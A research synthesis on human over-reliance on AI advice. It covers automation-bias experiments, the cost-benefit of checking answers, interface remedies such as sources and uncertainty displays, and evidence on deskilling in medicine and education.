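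*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gives the results of an older experiment with 27 radiologists, which found much larger effects. The radiologists rated how suspicious breast scans looked, with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience thus helped a great deal against wrong suggestions, but they still nearly halved the experts' accuracy.

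Some of this has little to do with AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of its label.

Other studies report smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more common but seemed to make it more severe. Both results are uncertain because the number of cases was small.

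### When the adviser is usually right

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational. But in the experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. Participants may have been sensibly relying on a source that had been useful to them before, unaware that the researchers had made it less accurate.

How much people gain from a chatbot depends heavily on its error rate. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If those effects stayed the same, people would benefit from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong half the time and still raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it to about 67%. In the third experiment, people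 with a bonus and feedback gained nothing from the chatbot, but only because they already got 64% right without it.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the AI system is statistically better than the person. But Shaw warned in The Capitol Forum's interview that someone who finds AI reliable for writing code may start to follow it on other subjects, such as mental health, without noticing that it is less reliable there. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because all the questions were of one kind and the chatbot's error rate never changed.

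Marcoccia and colleagues reply that following their AI can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was nearly always wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants could have known, and they got no warning that the AI was unreliable. When the researchers put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, the models got most of them right, so people used to such models could reasonably have expected a good answer.

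The effect of money is better evidence. When money was at stake, the advice was just as bad, but people asked for it less and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. This result is still partly compatible with rational behaviour, because people on a flat fee earn nothing extra by checking. An everyday user with a trivial question may also gain nothing by checking, but the tenant with a deposit at stake has something to gain.

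A more accurate AI would give fewer wrong answers, but people might be more likely to accept each one. People become complacent when a system usually works, so they may watch an AI that is right 98% of the time less closely than one that is right half the time. Neither research team varied the error rate to test this, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not test an AI that is usually correct.

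Studies in which the AI makes its own mistakes help fill this gap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

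The paper's figures imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better to copy all its answers. They rejected the AI's advice in 61 of the 171 cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only the doctor was right. They lost more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial from 2026, in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

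*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that this harm was even rarer in a trial of lung pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists made their reading worse by adopting its error in only 12, or 0.2% of the total.

How often AI turns a right answer into a wrong one depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the user would have been right in those cases, and how often the user then accepts the AI's answer. For the dermatologists, these rates were 12.5%, 52% and 35%, which multiply to 2.3% of all decisions. Experiments with planted errors set the AI's error rate artificially. They show that people can accept wrong answers at a high rate, even when they are trained professionals and even when they could have found the right answer. They can't show how often everyday users are misled, because that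 depends on the AI's actual error rate, which varies by topic and which users seldom know.

The third quantity also depends on how well supported the wrong answer looks. When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to back its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The difference is very large, though the numbers are small. The doctors also judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. If the tenant's letter cites a section of the housing act that doesn't exist, she can discover that by looking it up. A real section that doesn't say what the assistant claims is harder to catch, because she will find it in the act and may take that as confirmation.

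## Why people skip checking, and what gets them to check

If the letter cites a real section of the housing act, the tenant has to read that section to find out whether it supports her claim. Reading it is verification, which means checking an output against something other than the assistant's own assurance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes verification from scepticism, the recognition that an answer may need checking. The tenant was sceptical when she asked the assistant whether it was sure, but she did not verify its answer. Verification can also fail, for example if she misunderstands the section.

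### When a check is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and usually it only confirms an answer that was right. It is worth doing if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check in time and effort.

Suppose a diner asks an assistant to calculate a 20% tip on a $60 bill. There is a 1% chance that the answer is wrong, a mistake would cost $5, and redoing the sum would reveal it, so checking is worth 5 cents. If the diner values time at $18 an hour, or half a cent per second, a 20-second check costs 10 cents of time, more than it is worth. But doubling a tenth of the bill takes perhaps four seconds and costs 2 cents, so that check is worth making.

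Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give a child. The chance of error is again 1%, reading the leaflet in the box would reveal a mistake nine times in ten, and the parent would pay $20,000 to avoid the harm from a wrong dose. Checking is therefore worth $180, while the five minutes it takes cost $1.50. It would remain worthwhile until the chance of error fell below 1 in 12,000. As assistants improve, checking the tip will stop being worthwhile long before checking the dose does.

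People act on their own estimates of these quantities, and someone who never checks gets little evidence of how often the assistant is wrong. People may also ignore losses that fall on others. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Such rulings give a company more reason to check what its chatbot tells customers.

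*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward for being right was higher and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think.

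The effort of checking also affects whether an assistant is worth using. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, the assistant saved time only when prompting, checking and repairing its output took less work than doing the task the old way. Some users stopped relying on it even for tasks it could in principle do.

### What users do

In their experiment with factual questions, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on every question, and 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. Participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

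People who visited more of these websites were not clearly more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one. A search could therefore easily turn up the same mistake, so d in the inequality was low. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but clearly so only when the chatbot was right. A second AI therefore seems to have helped people accept right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

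Some people check an AI's answer by asking other people. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about legal advice from AI. In about 30 of them (19.6%), the user asked other Reddit users to assess an answer an AI had given them. Others compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". These users had already decided to check, so the posts can't show how common checking is.

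Larger datasets cover more ordinary use, but they record only what happens inside the chat. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in February, uses a framework that Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. The framework lists 24 behaviours for working safely and effectively with AI. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat, and Anthropic used a language model to look for those in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

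In 85.7% of the conversations, users iterated, building on earlier replies to improve the result. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely as those in the rest to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises users to keep the conversation going, but acknowledges that iteration may not cause the questioning. Part of the link probably comes from how iteration is measured, since a user who questions an answer is already returning to it, and a longer conversation gives users more chances to show any behaviour.

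In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, an app or computer code. Users then gave fuller instructions but questioned the result less:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a document, app or code |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
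| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may assume that work that looks finished doesn't need checking. Factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. Users may also check the result elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. If so, the index misses the most useful checks. It does count questions to Claude about its reasoning, but these are not verification because the same assistant answers them. The sample also includes only users of one product, who were probably early adopters.

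*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined how behaviour changes with the stakes. It used Anthropic's tools to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Of the conversations with a task to complete, 12% had high stakes, meaning the task was irreversible or had major public, financial or legal consequences.

People put more work into high-stakes tasks, roughly as the inequality predicts. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. People left most of the work to Claude in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

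The share of conversations in which people mainly reworked the output rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, but fell to 52% for high-stakes tasks, the next and highest level. Criticism was most common on tasks with moderate stakes, at 18%, and fell to about 12 or 13% on high-stakes tasks. The share in which people mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones.

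Shao and colleagues interpret this in two ways. In their results, they say people scrutinise output most closely when the stakes are highest, but in their conclusion they warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most. The data fit both, because someone who asks what a contract clause means may be checking the clause or preparing to sign the contract.

The classification is also uncertain. A language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers refined its instructions on ten sample conversations per category until its labels matched theirs on all ten. That match is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

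### Accepting more without detecting more

Some remedies for over-reliance change how readily people accept advice, and others change how well they tell right advice from wrong. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this difference clearly. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

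One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw the two assessments behind it, one based on photographs and the other on facts such as mileage. A third group saw the verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw the two assessments with an explanation for each.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
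| Verdict and split-up assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance", but it only measures accuracy, which the fullest display raised by about five points. The share of right advice followed and the share of wrong advice rejected add up to 112% in the first group and 113% in the last, so people were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy rose because they accepted more of both, and most of the advice was right.

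This can still be useful. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, so every group relied on the AI too little overall. If the rates in the table stayed the same, the fullest display would improve results with any AI that was right more than about 47% of the time and worsen them with a less accurate one. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the improvement would be almost nine points.

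Agreement between the two assessments seems to have persuaded people. When the assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Yet the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make its advice more likely to be right. The same model had produced both assessments, so they could share the same mistakes. Two assistants could likewise give the same wrong answer if both learned from the same misleading web pages.

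Participants received a fixed payment and no feedback, so they had little reason to work hard and no way to learn what the signals meant. Showing the split-up assessments raised accuracy by about two points on average, which could be due to chance. The difference between the plainest and fullest displays is more certain.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check, but only if checking the explanation takes less work than doing the task. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where finding the exit without help took much more work.

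Many earlier experiments found no such benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to tasks such as estimating the calories in a photographed meal, where checking the AI's figure for each ingredient takes about as much work as making the estimate without the AI. The used-car explanations had a related weakness, because they described the AI's reasoning but gave people no new evidence about the car.

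Sources are more useful because people can check the answer against them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about a document using passages retrieved from it, an AI-written explanation or only the full document. Passages and explanations both saved time, but explanations made people accept more answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks. For complex ones, the full document may make judgements more accurate, perhaps because a passage can omit an exception stated elsewhere.

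However, people often don't open sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links in earlier experiments. In their own study, the researchers instead put two evidence documents beside each answer and had 208 people evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

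Easy access to the evidence probably helped, as did the task itself. Participants had five minutes per claim and nothing to do except assess the AI, unlike someone who wants an answer and has other things to do. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83% of participants without explanations opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those with them.

Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no clear difference. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than participants in the used-car experiment did, but the task was different and everyone had access to the evidence. Without a comparison group that lacked this access, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

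The drawback was that people did not use 27% of the right verdicts and chose "do more research" instead. In real work, that would take time but need not lead to a wrong decision. Sources also make a wrong answer harder to reject when one of them seems to support it, as the earlier trial with dermatologists showed.

### Expressed uncertainty and abstention

A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" raises suspicion of every answer equally, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment, a warning made no difference to how medical students used diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tended to fail was more promising, and in another study it helped them detect errors in three areas.

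Marking individual answers as uncertain could be even more useful. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the wrong answers are marked, a user who checks only the marked ones will find most of the errors. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, checking those 20 will find about two.

Current signals of an AI's uncertainty may not be good enough. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

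None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check outside sources less. People may have treated the detailed display as if someone had already done the checking. Better scores might have helped. These came from ordinary methods applied to a small, older model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately kept the poor ones because models are often overconfident when wrong.

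Warren and colleagues also found that participants used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was no guide to accuracy. A certainty signal that tracks accuracy could therefore help people decide which verdicts to use, but a misleading one will also influence their choices.

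An assistant can also abstain from answering. Suppose it declines 15 of the 100 questions, including 6 of the 10 it would have got wrong. The user then receives 85 answers, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7% without any checking. However, the user also misses 9 answers that would have been right.

When an AI withholds some advice, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the decisions, chosen at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people changed their answer to the AI's recommendation on those two.

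Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, abstention raised this share from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Their acceptance of its advice did not clearly rise over the session, but it did not decline as it did among self-rated experts who always got advice.

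The AI's advice was always right in this experiment, so accepting more of it did no harm. The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who are confident in their own skills, but it can't show whether abstention helps anyone spot errors. The same effect could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

### Answering first and paying for accuracy

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by requiring their own answer first or making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment in which cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave cognitive forcing out.

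People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can see where the two disagree, and they can use that information well or badly. In the earlier 100-question example, where the AI scores 90 and the user 70, suppose they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. They then disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is wrong on 7 of these, or 21%. On the 66 questions where they agree, it is wrong on only 3, or about 5%. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of where to check.

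The user will score 97 if she looks up those 34 questions in a reliable source, but only 70, the same as without the AI, if she keeps her own answer whenever she disagrees with it. Cognitive forcing without a way to settle disagreements can therefore do more harm than good. It also requires the user to answer every question herself, which removes much of the reason for using an assistant.

Paying people for accuracy means they lose more by making a mistake, so more checks are worth making. Over-reliance fell as rewards rose in the maze experiments, and money also raised accuracy in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Shaw and Nave's bonus with feedback also helped people tell good advice from bad, without making them reject more of the good advice. But people could check those puzzles with a little arithmetic, and a bonus can't help someone who has no way of finding the error.

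### Which remedy suits which task

When a text can settle the question, as with a legal citation or a figure in a report, the best remedy is to put the relevant passage beside the answer. A careful reader should rarely reject good advice this way, because a right answer will usually match the passage. The tenant can do this herself by opening the act and reading the whole section. Clarifying questions are no substitute, because they made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

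Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a route through a maze or code that must produce a known result. For these tasks, an explanation or test that exposes mistakes can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while giving them little reason to reject good advice. Bonuses and feedback also have the best chance of working on these tasks. Employers can do something similar by giving staff time to check answers and later telling them which were wrong.

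Checking an AI's judgment of a used car's price takes about as much knowledge as judging the price yourself. For this task, explanations and visible agreement mainly persuade people to accept the AI's judgment. If the AI is known to be more accurate than its users, this persuasion improves their results, but always accepting its advice would improve them more. If its accuracy is unknown, a persuasive display is a poor choice.

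General warnings and cognitive forcing, when they work at all, make people accept less of an assistant's advice. People then reject some good advice too, so these measures are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, or if people can take their disagreements to a better source. Uncertainty scores and abstention could avoid much of this problem, but only if developers can make them match the assistant's real errors. None of these remedies can replace someone who knows the answer, so a parent who has lost a medicine's leaflet and is unsure about the dose should call a pharmacist.

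## Whether using AI weakens the user's own skills

A pharmacist knows the usual doses because she once learned them and has used them ever since. If her pharmacy gives her an AI assistant that checks every prescription, she may have forgotten some of them after five years. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A trainee who starts work with the assistant may never learn the doses, because the AI does the mental work that would have built the ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling. A colleague may still know the doses but read prescriptions less carefully because she expects the assistant to catch mistakes. She may then miss more errors when the assistant is down, even though she has not lost any of her skill.

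People often confuse three claims about AI's effect on skill, each of which needs different evidence. To show deskilling, the loss of skills people already had, researchers have to measure people's unaided performance before they get AI and again after months of use, then compare the change with that of similar people who never had AI. The decline must also persist after people stop expecting help. To show never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, researchers have to randomly assign learners to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it, ideally weeks later. If people do worse only while they expect help, their performance should recover without retraining once they get used to working alone.

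*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure called the skilling effect:

λ_t = (unaided performance at time t after earlier AI help) − (unaided performance at time t had there been no earlier help)

The paper treats a negative value as a sign of deskilling, but people who merely learned more slowly would also produce one. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), average scores rose by 1.95 points among people without AI and by 1.32 among those who could ask an AI cheaply. The skilling effect is therefore −0.63, yet both groups improved. (The difference is also weak evidence, with a one-sided p-value only just below 0.10.)

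### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspected growths. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, and the comparison covered only examinations they did without the AI.

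According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

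The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as their workload, may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel would help to test this, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes in its summary of the published objections that the study did not report it.

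The fall in detection may also reflect case mix, because adenomas are more common in some patients than in others, and the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. Statistical adjustment corrects only for differences that researchers record. The season also changed, and a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain mentions major changes to the endoscopy department partway through. A real loss of skill should also tend to lower the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly.

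The researchers defended their finding in The Hospitalist by saying that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. A problem in a single department is therefore unlikely to explain it, but a heavier workload could have affected everyone. They also found larger falls at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually look worse in the next three.

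*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than the Polish one, because doctors estimate the size by eye and no laboratory confirms what the polyp is.

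| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier level, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller one is possible.

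The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, but nearly all of this disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom these doctors found fewer polyps, had fallen from 26% to 15%. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates, also did only 56 of the 476 final examinations. Changes in the mix of patients and doctors can evidently move a raw detection rate by several percentage points, which is a reason to take the case-mix objection to the Polish study seriously.

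Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without AI, using it in about half, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the Polish fall was real, it may have happened because the doctors had come to expect help, and it may disappear once they stop using AI. One possible mechanism is that doctors move their eyes less when AI is also analysing the image, as an earlier eye-tracking study found. Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied much on the AI, which did not improve their results and had a sound signal that some doctors found disturbing.

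*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. But, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors also gain experience over three years, and this could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegians, who were on average 17 months further into the study by the final phase. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then testing both groups without it at intervals.

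### Learners who never acquire the skill

The evidence on learners is stronger because several research teams have randomly assigned people to use AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and involved about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

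KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes an experiment in which some pupils practised with a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version instructed to give hints without giving away the answer, and a control group had neither. Practice grades were 48% higher than the control group's with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group, while those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower.

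These are relative differences, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that the control group was learning least. The tutor more than doubled practice grades but produced no detectable benefit in the exam. It was useful because it prevented a loss, but high marks on assisted work did not show that pupils had learned more.

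Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. All had programmed in Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Both groups could search the web and had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

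Anthropic, where the research was done through a fellowship programme, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, and Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance, but all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

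The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had made more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin suggest that participants learned by working through these errors. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of errors to test it.

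The participants received a flat fee and were unlikely to need Trio again, unlike someone learning a library for a job. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later.

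Other experiments have found no harm, and one found a clear benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students given AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Cheating may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

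*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the gains people made on a task with AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it. The study found no detectable harm from AI use among people with either more or less education. The researchers avoid calling the carryover learning, because the exercise came immediately after the task and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new one. Participants might simply have remembered what the AI had just produced.

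*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares these experiments, also includes one by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants. Those who had help from ChatGPT got better essay scores, but showed no detectable difference in how much they learned. Because experiments have found harm, benefit and no effect, the average effect of "AI" on learning is not very useful. Better models may not change these results much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, possibly because the coursework rarely needed the stronger model.

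### When the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what people do in the minutes after they lose an AI assistant. In these experiments, 1,222 American adults solved a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The assistant already had each solution, so a user could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

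| Last three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with exclusions for failing an attention check, this removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could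 have been due to chance.

Adults who could do fractions at the start of a 15-minute session had hardly lost the ability by the end, so this is not deskilling in the ordinary sense. The control group's extra practice may explain part of the gap on fractions, but it is a less convincing explanation for reading, since five extra passages can't teach an adult much about how to read. People seem to have put less effort into the reading task. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that unaided work feels harder than before.

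If so, the experiments mainly show the effect of expecting help. They can't show how long that effect lasts, because the test began as soon as participants lost access to the AI. Retesting the same people the next day would help distinguish a brief decline from a lasting one. People with nothing to gain from a right answer may also give up sooner than they would in an exam or at work. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects may build up over months of daily use, which is possible but untested.

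### What surveys can add

Surveys cover longer use but can't show what caused what. The best known, by Lee and colleagues (2025), questioned 319 people who use AI in office and professional work. As *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises it, people with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They also described their effort shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

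People can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it. Someone who uses a calculator for long division, for example, may still be able to do it by hand. The respondents also judged their own thinking, and someone who has stopped thinking critically may find that hard to notice.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their coursework habits. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less desire to understand the material and less critical thinking. Students one standard deviation higher in AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection. Previous experience with AI did not seem to protect them.

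The researchers describe a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits of thought and weaker habits lead to more use. But they surveyed each student only once. Students who already disliked reflecting on their work may have turned to AI for that reason, and an overloaded timetable could lead students both to reflect less and to use AI more. The researchers acknowledge that they found only associations and that students with strong views may have been more likely to respond. These surveys are a reason to run longer experiments, but they are weak evidence that AI causes the decline.

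### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing a skill does harm only if somebody will need it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science. The consultants could no longer do it when the AI was gone, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These consultants had no data science skills to lose, and they may not need any if the AI remains available.

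Shen and Tamkin expect some programming skills to lose value. They think remembering a function's exact syntax will matter less than designing a system well, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also contrasts the evidence of deskilling with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

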